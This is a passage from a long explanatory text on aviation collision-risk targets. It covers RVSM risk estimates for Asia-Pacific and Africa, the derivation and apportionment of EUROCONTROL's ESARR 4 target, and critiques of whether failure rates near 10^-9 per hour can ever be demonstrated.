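- operational risk: 1.41 × 10^-9, with no separate target
- total risk: 1.51 × 10^-9, against a target of 5 × 10^-9

Forty-two of the 65 reported deviations had no duration, so they did not count as time at a wrong level. The 13-minute error accounted for about a quarter of the total time but a much larger share of the risk, because it happened on a two-way route. Five more errors like it would have raised the area's risk to its target.

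### Results for 2025

According to AAMA's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026), ICAO requires the agencies to monitor height-keeping, the average risk across RVSM airspace and the risk from operational errors, and to report the results at regional and global meetings. The estimates for Asia and the Pacific in 2025, from the meeting record, were as follows (risks are in units of 10^-9 fatal accidents per flight hour):

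| Airspace | Flight hours (millions) | Technical | Operational | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific | 1.96 | 0.09 | 7.96 | 8.05 |
| Japan | 1.88 | 0.35 | 2.86 | 3.21 |
| Australia and neighbours | 1.35 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Indonesia | 0.85 | 0.15 | 2.03 | 2.17 |
| Southeast Asia | 5.64 | 1.36 | 0.46 | 1.82 |
| South Asia and Indian Ocean | 3.12 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 1.14 |
| Mongolia | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 1.04 |
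| South Korea | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| China | 2.34 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Every area met the technical target, most by a wide margin. Only the Pacific's risk was above the target for all causes combined, and almost all of that risk was operational.

ICAO's *2025 Asia Pacific Consolidated Safety Report* (2026) groups the same results into two larger areas. The estimated risk is 5.67 × 10^-9 for the Pacific and Japan, which is still above the target, and 1.55 × 10^-9 for the rest of Asia, with Australia and its neighbours. Whether an area exceeds the target depends partly on where its boundaries are drawn, since the average of the two figures, weighted by flight hours, is about 2.6 × 10^-9, and the whole region assessed as a single area would be well below the target.

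The Pacific area, including Japan, had 147 height deviations in 2025, and the Asian area had 813, but aircraft spent almost the same total time at wrong levels in each, 383 and 384 minutes. The average deviation lasted 2.6 minutes in the Pacific area and less than half a minute in the Asian area. One Pacific error, over the open ocean, lasted 64 minutes. Controllers with good surveillance often catch a mistake before it matters. Near the boundary between South Korean and Chinese control, for example, there were 86 reported errors but no operational risk, because the receiving controllers noticed every one before the aircraft entered their airspace.

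The results depend on how fully deviations are reported. Indonesia produced one report of a height or horizontal deviation for every 4,349 flight hours in 2025, and Southeast Asia one for every 46,259. Southeast Asian crews and controllers are unlikely to make only a tenth as many mistakes. The Monitoring Agency for Asia Region (MAAR) warned that some reports may be missing, because six control areas, including Delhi and Hanoi, had filed reports showing no deviations over the past three years. It had received no data from Afghanistan since August 2021.

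This makes trends difficult to interpret. In Australia and its neighbours, reported height deviations rose from 71 in 2024 to 123 in 2025, and estimated risk rose from 0.92 × 10^-9 to 2.24 × 10^-9. The meeting record describes the higher rate of reports as a significant improvement. The increase could therefore reflect greater danger or more honest reporting, and an area that encourages people to report their errors may look less safe as a result.

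In South Asia and the Indian Ocean, by contrast, MAAR's estimate of the total risk fell from 4.05 × 10^-9 in 2023 to 2.21 × 10^-9 in 2024 and 1.14 × 10^-9 in 2025, when the number of reports halved. Some of the fall is probably real, since satellite surveillance now covers Indian airspace and helps controllers catch errors early, but neither the risk estimate nor the number of reports shows how much of it is real.

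Interference with satellite navigation is a newer concern. In June 2026 the European and North Atlantic agencies described a growing number of jamming and spoofing incidents, in which someone blocks or falsifies the signals. These incidents affect both flights and the monitoring of altimeters. The Asia-Pacific agencies have since added a category for them to their reports.

### The African studies

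The other regions that adopted the smaller separation had good reason to expect to meet the targets, but analysts calculated in advance that Africa would not meet them.

The states of the Africa and Indian Ocean region planned to reduce vertical separation in September 2006 and had adopted both targets. *Pre-Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM in the Africa Indian Ocean Region* (2005), by the Dutch national aerospace laboratory (NLR), estimates the risk for each target. The laboratory found that technical risk would meet its target but total risk would not without major improvements. It warned that the true total risk was probably higher than its estimate because people were not reporting all large height deviations.

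The region's planners were told to reduce the number and size of the errors, and to improve reporting. Fewer and smaller errors lower the risk estimate, but better reporting raises it by revealing more errors. Moek and Smeltink repeated the assessment with data for 2006. Technical risk again met its target. Total risk had fallen considerably, to about 1.5 × 10^-8, but was still three times the target. They advised caution even about this result because errors were still under-reported and the traffic data had weaknesses.

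The technical result was not very reassuring. Modern airliners carry much the same altimeters in Africa as elsewhere, so an equipment standard that works in one region should work in another. But communication between control centres and the habit of reporting mistakes depend on the region.

African states eventually reduced the separation, and by 2012 ICAO described the reduced separation as in use worldwide. The region does not seem to have solved the problem completely. ARMA found no significant change in its data for 2024 and still speaks of getting the region "closer to" the target. It plans to assess the 2025 data separately for each control area, which should show where the risk is concentrated.

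### When a region exceeds its target

If an aircraft fails its height measurement, the monitoring agency informs the operator and the state responsible, which looks for the cause. If the investigation is unsatisfactory, the state may suspend or withdraw the operator's approval to fly with the reduced separation. After a repair, the aircraft must pass another independent height measurement.

The consequences are milder when a whole region misses the target. ICAO gives overall responsibility to a regional planning group, which reviews the airspace every year. If risk exceeds the target, the group should find out why and take action "to attempt to reduce" it. If altimeters are the cause, the group has to strengthen the equipment standard or its enforcement. If aircraft pass each other too often, it may redesign the routes or restrict traffic.

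The Pacific area exceeded its collision risk target every year from 2016 to 2019, and again in 2024 and 2025, but its controllers continued to keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically. In practice, exceeding the target leads to investigation and repair. This is sensible if returning to 2,000 feet would crowd aircraft onto fewer levels and create other dangers, but it also means a region can exceed its target for years.

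Most repairs address errors made when one control centre hands an aircraft over to the next. In *Elevated Risk of Mid Air Collision at Airspace Boundaries in RVSM Airspace* (2025), the Malaysian regulator, CAAM, told airlines and air navigation service providers to examine how they contribute to these errors. The Asia-Pacific group keeps a list of "hot spots" where errors or risk are concentrated, and a hot spot normally stays on it until the centres have completed their improvements.

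One hot spot is the busy traffic between Hawaii and the US mainland. In 37 of the 42 deviations there in 2025, a control centre had passed on a change to an aircraft's details late or not at all. Controllers now have a tool that warns them of conflicts caused by wrong information, but they must start it themselves. The number of deviations barely changed from 2024, but their total duration halved and the estimated risk fell from 15.1 × 10^-9 to 6.4 × 10^-9. Honolulu's control centre expects to have a new automation system in full use in 2027.

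Some repairs are simple. Manila used to send details of each flight to the Japanese control centre at Fukuoka 30 minutes before the aircraft reached the boundary. It now sends them 20 minutes before, so one team can handle the whole transfer instead of two, and only one such error remained in 2025. Other repairs need a neighbour's cooperation. South Korea finished preparing an automatic data link with Shanghai's control centre in June 2023, but trials had not begun by mid-2026 because China reported technical obstacles. An automatic link also doesn't always solve the problem. The boundary between Manila and the Indonesian centre at Ujung Pandang has had one since 2020 and is still a hot spot.

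Authorities can also lower the estimate without waiting for another year of flying. ICAO says that once they judge that the cause of a large height error has gone, it may be reasonable to leave errors of that type out of later calculations. If the repair worked, this is fair, because including the old errors would exaggerate the present risk. But a region could also be counted as back within its target because authorities were too optimistic about a repair.

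### One collision in 40 years

None of these results comes from counting collisions. At 10 million flight hours a year, a rate of 5 × 10^-9 gives

10,000,000 × 5 × 10^-9 = 0.05 fatal accidents a year.

Because one collision counts as two accidents, this is 0.025 collisions a year, or one in 40 years on average. A region exactly at its target would have a 78% chance of going ten years without a collision. If the true risk were four times the target, the chance would still be 37%. A decade without a collision is therefore weak evidence that a region meets its target. An authority would need about 120 years of unchanged flying without a collision to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than the target.

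The 2025 results show the same problem. At that year's flight hours, the estimated risk in the Pacific area corresponds to one collision in 92 years, while just meeting the target would correspond to one in 104 years. The estimate therefore counts as a breach, although nobody could tell the two rates apart by waiting for collisions.

So the agencies check the inputs to the model instead: altimeter errors, minutes at wrong levels and the number of passings, all of which occur often enough to measure within a year. The answer then depends on the model being right, and a regional total gives little help in preventing the next error. *Collision risk quantification for pairs of recorded aircraft trajectories* explains that aggregate models allow a direct comparison with a target but do not describe individual encounters between aircraft, so analysts cannot use them to study causes and effects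 in detail. The specialists still have to read the reports one at a time to do that.

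## How a European target is divided among states, service providers and hazards

ICAO's collision targets are averages over a whole region, so they do not limit the risk from any one country, control centre or piece of equipment. In 2001 European regulators adopted a target that states and service providers could divide into smaller ones, down to targets for single hazards such as showing a controller the wrong status for an aircraft.

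EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), usually called ESARR 4, allows air traffic management (ATM) to contribute directly to at most 1.55 × 10^-8 accidents per flight hour, or 2.31 × 10^-8 per flight. A contribution is direct if the accident would not have happened without some ATM event, such as a controller's error or a radar failure. The target covers commercial aeroplanes above 2.25 tonnes in the states of the European Civil Aviation Conference. Whenever an air navigation service provider changes its procedures or equipment, it has to identify the hazards and show that their risk is consistent with the target.

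ESARR 4's limit is almost identical to ICAO's 1.5 × 10^-8 for all en-route collisions, but the two measure different things. ICAO's limit covers only fatal en-route collisions and counts each one twice. ESARR 4 counts each collision once and also covers runway collisions, flights into terrain, and accidents that cause only serious injury or major damage. The main conclusion of EUROCONTROL's *Safety Minima Study* (2000), a survey of existing targets, was that nobody should compare two targets without first checking what each one covers and assumes.

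ESARR 4 sorts the effects of hazards into five classes, from accidents down to no effect on safety, but sets a numerical limit only for accidents. EUROCONTROL had no reliable European data on less serious incidents, so it left states to set their own limits for those. Providers that meet the accident limit must still make further improvements whenever these are reasonable.

### Where 1.55 × 10^-8 comes from

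The target began as a limit on a number. European states had agreed on a strategy under which accidents caused by ATM should not become more frequent, however much traffic grew. According to EUROCONTROL's *Explanatory Material on ESARR 4 Requirements*, this was difficult to apply when traffic changed every year, so EUROCONTROL assumed a rate of growth and converted the number into a rate. EUROCONTROL's *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima* (2004) gives the calculation in a form that states can reuse:

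**target = past accidents per year × share with a direct ATM contribution ÷ flight hours expected in 2015**

For Europe as a whole, EUROCONTROL used accidents from 1988 to 1999 and a share of 2%. These inputs imply that accidents of all kinds would occur at a rate of

1.55 × 10^-8 ÷ 0.02 = 7.75 × 10^-7 per flight hour

in 2015. If the forecast for that year was 20 million flight hours, for example, the past record must have been 15.5 accidents a year:

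15.5 × 0.02 ÷ 20,000,000 = 1.55 × 10^-8.

That would be 0.31 ATM accidents a year, or about one every three years, in both the 1990s and 2015. The number stays constant because the calculation divides past accidents by future hours.

The 2% figure for ATM's direct contribution came from professional judgement, which EUROCONTROL then checked against 20 years of accidents. It is the most fragile input because it depends on what counts as a direct contribution. EUROCONTROL's draft guide for navigation projects calls this "surprisingly difficult" to define, since different groups set the boundaries of ATM differently and those boundaries may change. The draft uses a different method and puts ATM's contribution at 2.5 × 10^-8 per flight hour, about 60% higher than the figure in ESARR 4.

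The three significant figures in 1.55 × 10^-8 therefore suggest more precision than the inputs can support. Spriggs (2017), in *A different Historical Question*, an engineer at the British service provider NATS, recalls that analysts first worked out the rate per flight and then converted it by assuming that a flight lasts 90 minutes. He had since seen a standard from another field that divided one rounded figure by the other and concluded that the average flight lasts 89.4 minutes. (The convention itself was reasonable. By the totals in EUROCONTROL's *PRR 2007*, a review of that year's air traffic, flights averaged about 87 minutes.)

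### Five steps to a national target

EUROCONTROL's guidance lets each state repeat the calculation with its own data:

1. Find the average number of accidents per year to which ATM directly contributed.
2. Forecast the flight hours for 2015.
3. Divide the first figure by the second.
4. Compare the result with 1.55 × 10^-8. If the national rate is higher, use the European one. If it is lower, use either.
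5. Decide on the final target, which may be stricter than the European one.

The method is optional. Two invented states, each expecting 2 million flight hours in 2015, show how it works:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Record for 1988–1999 | One accident with a direct ATM contribution | 12 accidents, none with a direct ATM contribution |
| ATM accidents per year | 1 ÷ 12 = 0.083 | 12 ÷ 12 × 2% = 0.02 |
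| Calculated rate per flight hour | 4.2 × 10^-8 | 1.0 × 10^-8 |
| National target | 1.55 × 10^-8 | 1.0 × 10^-8 or 1.55 × 10^-8 |

State B's own record would give a target of zero. EUROCONTROL suggests that a state in this position apply the European share of 2% to all its accidents, as in the table, or ask a group of experts for a more suitable percentage. A state with no recorded accidents of any kind should first search ICAO's database. If it finds nothing there either, it can adopt 1.55 × 10^-8.

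Most states probably end up with the European rate whatever their record. A state with one ATM accident in 12 years would need more than 5.4 million flight hours a year to calculate a stricter rate. France, with the busiest airspace in Europe, had 2 million in 2003 and would have reached only about 3.5 million by 2015 even under EUROCONTROL's highest forecast. So a state with one such accident has to use the European rate, as does a state with no accidents, because it has no other rate to use. Only states that apply a percentage to a fairly good overall record, like State B, are likely to calculate a lower rate.

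The traffic forecast also affects the target, though less than the accident record does. In 2003 EUROCONTROL's forecasts ranged from 2.5% to 4.7% growth a year, and it advised states without their own forecast to prefer the highest. Over 12 years, the highest forecast makes a target about 22% stricter than the lowest would. EUROCONTROL expected the first national targets to be very uncertain and wanted states to review them regularly as better data arrived.

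### The same rate for every state

Each state receives a rate, and none receives a slice of a fixed number of European accidents. At 1.55 × 10^-8, the number that a state may have depends only on how much flying it controls. The flight hours below are for 2003 and come from Brooker (2006), in *The European Single Sky Needs High Quality, Simple Incident Reporting*:

| Airspace | Controlled flight hours | Average years between ATM accidents at the limit |
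|---|---|---|
| France | 1,999,000 | 32 |
| United Kingdom | 1,225,000 | 53 |
| Belgium | 108,000 | 600 |
| Malta | 32,000 | 2,000 |
| All 33 states listed | 10,755,000 | 6 |

This arrangement leaves states very little to negotiate. If French traffic grows by half, France's allowance grows by half and Belgium's stays the same. If the European total were fixed, France would have to lower its rate by a third or persuade other states to give up part of their allowances.

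With 2 million flight hours each, the two invented states may each have 0.031 ATM accidents a year. State A therefore has to cut its accidents by almost two-thirds, while State B could have 55% more than before. Some countries objected to allowing such an increase. They read the European strategy as a promise that the number of accidents would not rise in any country, so a country like State B would have to keep its own stricter rate.

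A fixed rate keeps the number of accidents across Europe constant only if the traffic forecast is right. The same rate permits more accidents than planners intended if there is more traffic than forecast, and fewer if there is less. A draft of the TLS Apportionment Method, EUROCONTROL's procedure for dividing the target, stated that the rate would stay at 1.55 × 10^-8 until 2015 and that EUROCONTROL would probably lower it after that.

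As with ICAO's target, accidents are too rare to show whether Europe meets the limit, let alone whether a single country does. In 2007 European flights totalled 14.7 million hours, so the limit allowed an average of 0.23 ATM accidents. One occurred, a runway collision in Bucharest. That is more than four times the average allowed, but a system exactly at the limit would have at least one accident in 20% of years with that much traffic.

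States could use incidents instead, since these are far more common. Brooker writes the relation as

**collision rate = reported incidents × collisions per incident ÷ (flight hours × share of incidents reported)**

and finds problems with every term. The share reported is probably the worst. In 2003 Belgium's controllers filed 0.39 reports per 1,000 flight hours about alerts from airborne collision-avoidance equipment, and France's filed 0.01. More than half of the states in the comparison filed none. As with height deviations in Asia, these gaps probably reflect reporting habits more than safety, so the common European rate does not yet allow a fair comparison of states.

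### When limits can be repeated and when they must be divided

Each state can use the full rate because an hour of flight in French airspace is not also an hour in Belgian airspace. If every state stays within 1.55 × 10^-8 for the hours flown in its airspace, the European average does too. Two control centres that handle different aircraft can also each use the full rate.

Within one centre, however, the radar, radios and flight-plan computer all serve the same aircraft during the same hour, so their risks add up. If ten such systems each caused accidents at 1.55 × 10^-8 per flight hour, the total would be ten times the target. EUROCONTROL warns that a provider could "unscrupulously" divide its system into many parts and let each one use the full limit. To prevent this, the provider has to define the part it is changing and explain how that part fits into the whole.

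ESARR 4 does not specify how to divide the target among these parts. EUROCONTROL explained that more than one method could work and that nobody had a reliable model of how ATM hazards lead to accidents. It left each provider to propose a method and the national regulator to accept or reject it. Besides the divisions by phase of flight and by function, a provider may assume a maximum number of hazards that could lead to an accident, as long as it justifies the number and checks it over time.

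### The margin left for failures

The TLS Apportionment Method starts from the fact that air traffic control exists to reduce a danger that is already there. If controllers went home, aircraft would still be flying and some would collide. A chemical plant, by contrast, creates its own hazard when it fails. EUROCONTROL therefore distinguishes three levels of risk:

- the risk without the service
- the lowest achievable risk, which remains even if the service always works as specified
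- the tolerable risk, which is the target

Only the difference between the last two is available for failures. Suppose that without control there would be 10^-5 accidents per flight hour, that a service which never failed would reduce this to 0.25 × 10^-8, and that the target is 1.55 × 10^-8. The margin for failures is then

1.55 × 10^-8 − 0.25 × 10^-8 = 1.3 × 10^-8 per flight hour.

If the service left a risk of 2 × 10^-8 even when nothing failed, there would be no margin for failures, and buying more reliable equipment would not help. The provider would have to improve the service itself, for example by keeping aircraft farther apart or using more accurate radar. A provider therefore has to estimate the risk of normal operation before it can set a limit for any hazard.

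The method then works downwards in three stages. The provider sets targets for the service as a whole, decides what functions the service must perform and how often each may fail, and turns these limits into requirements for particular equipment, people and procedures. Between the first stage and the last, analysts use two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a hazard and traces what might happen next, including anything that could still prevent an accident. A fault tree, like the one for the thrust reverser, works back from the hazard to its causes.

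### An example: vertical separation

EUROCONTROL's *Example of TLS Apportionment Method* applies these steps to an imaginary control centre that handles only en-route traffic, at the heights where aircraft fly 1,000 feet apart. Because the centre controls no other phase of flight, it receives the whole 1.55 × 10^-8. The first division is between vertical and horizontal separation:

| Part of the target | Limit per flight hour | Share |
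|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 2.5 × 10^-9 | 16% |
| Horizontal separation | 1.3 × 10^-8 | 84% |

The vertical limit of 2.5 × 10^-9 has the same value as ICAO's limit for technical risk, but it corresponds to ICAO's limit of 5 × 10^-9 for all vertical causes. It is half that figure because EUROCONTROL counts a collision once, while ICAO counts it as two accidents. Horizontal separation gets the remainder, 1.3 × 10^-8, which is 84% of the total. The example does not show that a centre can achieve this. The only argument given is that a much better division is unlikely when horizontal separation already has so much of the total.

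The next step accounts for the lowest achievable risk, which is the risk that remains when nothing fails. A collision model from the European programme to reduce vertical separation had shown that this risk was no more than 1% of the target, so EUROCONTROL treats it as negligible and keeps the full 2.5 × 10^-9 for failures.

The analysts then identify seven hazards. They include a controller assigning an unsuitable level, a pilot leaving the assigned level and an altimeter error that nobody can detect. Each hazard may cause an equal part of the risk:

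2.5 × 10^-9 ÷ 7 = 3.6 × 10^-10 accidents per flight hour.

This limits the accidents that result from the hazard. To find how often the hazard itself may occur, analysts divide by the probability that it leads to an accident:

**maximum frequency of a hazard = its accident limit ÷ chance that it causes an accident**

The first hazard in the example is a complete loss of the vertical separation function. EUROCONTROL assumes that controllers will be unable to separate the aircraft horizontally in 20% of cases, and that another aircraft will be directly above or below in one case in 1,000. The chance of an accident is 0.2 × 0.001 = 2 × 10^-4, so the function may fail

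3.6 × 10^-10 ÷ (2 × 10^-4) = 1.8 × 10^-6 times per flight hour,

or about once in 560,000 hours. The 20% is a guess that the analysts had to make before they knew why vertical separation might fail. A power cut could disable both kinds of separation, so the guess becomes a requirement: once vertical separation has failed, the chance that horizontal separation fails as well must not exceed 20%. If it were 50%, the permitted frequency would fall to 0.7 × 10^-6.

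Another hazard is that the controller's display shows an aircraft as approved for the reduced separation when it is not. EUROCONTROL assumes that the crew will notice and tell the controller nine times in ten. If they don't, a collision still requires another aircraft directly above or below and, in most cases, a large altimeter error. The chance of an accident from this hazard is 1.15 × 10^-7.

When the crew does notice, however, the controller has to find 2,000 feet of space for the aircraft. EUROCONTROL assumes that this extra work leads to an accident one time in a million. That adds 9 × 10^-7 to the probability that the hazard causes an accident, bringing it to about 1.0 × 10^-6. The hazard can therefore be allowed to occur 3.5 × 10^-4 times per flight hour, or about once in 2,800 hours. Nearly 90% of the estimated risk comes from the workload assumption, for which the example gives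 no evidence. If the workload effect were left out, the display could be wrong almost nine times as often.

The two hazards have the same accident allowance, but one is allowed to occur about 200 times as often as the other, so equal shares of the risk lead to different equipment requirements. As with the Concorde limit, these limits depend on how many hazards are counted. With three more hazards, every limit would have to fall by 30%.

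### One scheme for several providers

A method that each provider can adapt will produce different answers to the same question. In 2007, the providers in FABEC, a block of airspace that covers Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland, commissioned a comparison of their methods. Brüggen, who chaired FABEC's safety committee, reports in *Safety Risk Assessment Process for multi-ANSP changes* that the methods had similar steps but fundamentally different criteria for acceptable risk. National regulators had nevertheless approved all the methods. A change that affected several countries, such as a new route, could pass in one country and fail in another.

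By 2013 the providers had developed a common scheme. They started from worldwide accidents between 2000 and 2009 of the kinds that air traffic control is supposed to prevent, mainly collisions in the air and on the ground. They allowed for 16% more traffic between 2007 and 2018, then assumed that each control unit has 100 hazards, the same round number that the Concorde authorities used for aircraft. In the air, accidents from any one hazard are acceptable at a rate of up to 10^-10 per flight hour and tolerable at up to 10^-9. Less serious effects may occur 1,000, 10,000 or 1,000,000 times as often, depending on their severity.

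Brüggen compares the scheme with ESARR 4 in two ways, with opposite results. In one, which covers all accidents with a direct ATM contribution, the scheme is about four times less stringent than ESARR 4's 2.31 × 10^-8 per flight. He attributes a factor of two to ESARR 4's traffic forecasts, which were too high. EUROCONTROL had divided the number of accidents by more flying than took place, so its rate was stricter than needed to keep that number constant. He does not explain the other factor of two in the slides. It may come from different accident data, or from different views of which accidents ATM directly contributes to.

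For effects in the air alone, the scheme is stricter:

100 × 10^-10 = 10^-8 per flight hour,

which is 1.55 times lower than ESARR 4's limit. Both comparisons can be right because ESARR 4's figure also has to cover runways and taxiways, for which FABEC has separate limits. The second comparison also assumes that the hazards average no more than 10^-10. If all 100 were at the top of the tolerable range, the total would be 10^-7, more than six times ESARR 4's limit. Brüggen expects few hazards to be in that range and many to be well below it. That may be true, but the scheme does not require anyone to add them up.

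In an example in the slides, a control centre handles 500,000 flight hours a year, and a hazard is expected to have a certain effect ten times a year. Brüggen gives the frequency as 0.2 × 10^-5 per flight hour, but the correct figure is 2 × 10^-5. If the effect were in the third severity class, this mistake would make an unacceptable frequency appear tolerable.

FABEC also allows two alternatives to absolute limits, and a provider can choose among the three for each hazard. In the relative approach, analysts estimate the present risk and judge whether the change would raise or lower it. In the proxy approach, they measure something connected with risk that is easier to observe. For instance, if a control tower replaces paper flight strips with electronic ones, controllers may spend more time looking at a screen and less looking out of the window. The provider can measure screen time in a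 simulator before and after the change, and require that it not increase. This measurement is probably more informative than an estimate of whether the new strips will cause an accident once in ten billion flight hours, but the provider cannot add screen time to the other risks in a budget.

### From a European number to local criteria

EU law at first followed ESARR 4. In a regulation on air navigation services, the European Commission (2005) stated that it should identify and adopt the relevant parts of EUROCONTROL's requirement. It replaced those rules in 2011 and later replaced the 2011 rules with Regulation 2017/373. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-ATS* (2017) provides guidance for that regulation.

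The 2017 regulation does not set a European accident rate. For each change, the provider chooses criteria, which may be a quantitative level of risk or another measure related to risk, much as in the FABEC scheme. The criteria must normally show that the service will be at least as safe after the change as before it, and the provider must justify any exception. Providers can therefore still use numerical targets, but 1.55 × 10^-8 is no longer the common starting point. In 2017 Spriggs said ESARR 4 had been obsolete in the EU for more than a decade.

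The newer test is much easier to apply because a provider can compare two versions of a service without knowing how many hazards the service has or their total risk. But two centres with very different levels of risk can both pass, and each can stay at its own level indefinitely.

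## Whether such small probabilities can be demonstrated

The European rules of 2017 let a provider compare a changed service with the old one, so nobody has to show that a hazard occurs less than once in a billion hours. Aircraft manufacturers still have to show something of the kind for every catastrophic failure condition. Critics have argued for decades that they cannot:

1. A limit controls risk only if the regulator can tell whether a design meets it.
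2. No affordable test can show a rate of 10^-9 per flight hour before an aircraft enters service.
3. A calculation can produce such a rate, but only from assumptions that are far more likely than one in a billion to be wrong.
4. So when a regulator approves a design, nobody knows whether it meets the limit.

A small example illustrates the third step. Suppose engineers calculate a rate of 10^-9, but there is a 1% chance that they have overlooked a connection between two safeguards, which would raise the true rate to 10^-6. The rate they should expect is then

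0.99 × 10^-9 + 0.01 × 10^-6 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-8,

or eleven times the calculated one. Nearly all of it comes from the doubt about the assumption, so better data on the parts would hardly help.

### How long a test would take

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and even a test of that length would not be enough. A system that fails at exactly 10^-9 per hour has a 37% chance of getting through it without a failure. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than the limit, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system at the limit would survive it only 5% of the time:

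e^(−T × 10^-9) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 × 10^9 hours, or about 342,000 years.

Testers can divide the hours among several copies of the system. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a study from NASA, note that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. With ten copies running day and night, the FAA's four numerical limits would require the following tests:

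| Class of failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10^-3 | 3,000 | 12 days |
| Major | 10^-5 | 300,000 | 3.4 years |
| Hazardous | 10^-7 | 30 million | 340 years |
| Catastrophic | 10^-9 | 3 billion | 34,000 years |

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely and are quick to test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to them.

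For hardware, engineers can avoid the problem by testing parts instead of systems. The valve in the thrust reverser example fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, which a manufacturer can measure. Engineers then calculate the very small probability by multiplying that rate by the chance that the lock is broken. This is harder to do for software errors.

### Debugging and its diminishing returns

Testing a program and repairing each error found could take impractically long to reach a very small chance of failure. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from such repairs using data on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 errors to reach a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and the last of those errors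 would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why a program's reliability improves more slowly as engineers fix its errors. The errors that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the errors each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new error, possibly a worse one, and engineers would need another long run without failures to be confident that it had not.

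### What a failure-free history supports

How much should an observer conclude from a program that has never failed? Littlewood and Strigini answer with Bayesian statistics, in which the observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. For someone who starts with no information about the rate, they derive

**chance of no failure in a further time t = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)**

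where t₀ is the time the program has already run without failing. After 1,000 good hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000, and about a one in a million chance of another billion. An observer who wants even odds of a billion good hours must already have seen a billion.

Someone with strong prior beliefs can claim more, but the claim then comes almost entirely from those beliefs. In another of their examples, an observer wants to conclude, after only a thousand hours of testing, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. To conclude this, the observer essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

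Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a belief, including the developer's record. If a method has produced acceptable programs in all n attempts, an observer who started without an opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, that leaves a one in twelve chance that the next program falls short. Mathematical proofs can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification itself may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence justifies more confidence than any one of them, but not, in their judgement, enough to support a probability as low as 10^-9.

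### Why two programs tend to fail together

Several programs together might reach 10^-9 even if one cannot. Separate teams write them from the same specification, and the aircraft follows the majority. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three programs run once a second and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together about 1.1 × 10^-8 times per hour. Without independence, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10^-2 per hour.

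The best-known test of independence is an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

One reason is that different people make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini give another, which applies even if the teams never influence each other: some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each program fails on a tenth of these, and that neither ever fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, so the simple product for two programs is one in a million. But on a hard input the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, and the overall rate is

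0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10^-4,

a hundred times the product.

Engineers also cannot establish independence by testing the programs together. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail at a rate of 10^-5 per hour. If their failures were independent, a given pair would fail together at a rate of 10^-10 per hour. If the true joint rate were 10^-7, a hundred years of testing would still have a better than 90% chance of showing no joint failures. The engineers would then probably conclude that the programs were independent and underestimate the joint rate by a factor of a thousand. Experiments can therefore disprove independence in fairly unreliable programs but cannot prove it in very reliable ones. Using separate programs together may still be worthwhile, since experiments suggest that the combination fails less often than a single program.

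### What regulators claim for the numbers

Aviation authorities accept much of this for software. The committee that wrote the 1985 edition of DO-178, the industry's standard for airborne software, examined ways to estimate the probability of software errors. It concluded that none could be trusted enough for certification, and set no numerical requirement. Authorities rely instead on development assurance, which prescribes how thoroughly engineers must work.

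Even when engineers can calculate the probability of a failure, a result of 10^-9 has never been sufficient by itself to show compliance. The FAA says its guidance supplements the "engineering and operational judgment" used to show compliance, and its 1988 circular likewise called numerical probabilities aids to engineering judgment.

This is a reasonable answer to the first step of the argument. A fault tree can show that one design is a hundred times worse than another, or that everything depends on a single lock, even if its total is wrong by a factor of ten. The answer is weaker if the limits are supposed to be parts of a budget. The Concorde derivation allotted 10^-7 per flight hour to all system failures together and included no allowance for design errors. If some causes have no number, nobody can add up all the causes and compare the sum with the total.

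Littlewood and Strigini object to exempting software from numerical requirements when other sources of risk must meet them. If the 10^-9 limit came from an analysis of the risk to the aircraft, they argue, it has to cover every cause of the failure, including design mistakes. They prefer to design systems so that no program has to be that reliable. For example, draft guidance for British nuclear plants told assessors never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to have a separate safeguard.

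### Downer's explanation of the safety record

Airliners are nevertheless about as safe as the calculations predict. This is a puzzle for Downer, who argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that such reliability should be impossible to achieve, because even the most rigorous tests and models can contain undetected errors. His solution, set out at length in the article *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), is that the calculations neither make aircraft safe nor allow regulators to predict their safety.

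Downer starts by noting that it is hard to know whether a test resembles real flight in every way that matters. For instance, engine makers fire freshly killed birds into running engines, but specialists still disagree about how many birds to use, what type, and how fast to fire them. Such doubts are harmless for most products, but a system that must run for a billion hours can fail through a combination of circumstances so rare that nobody thought to test for it.

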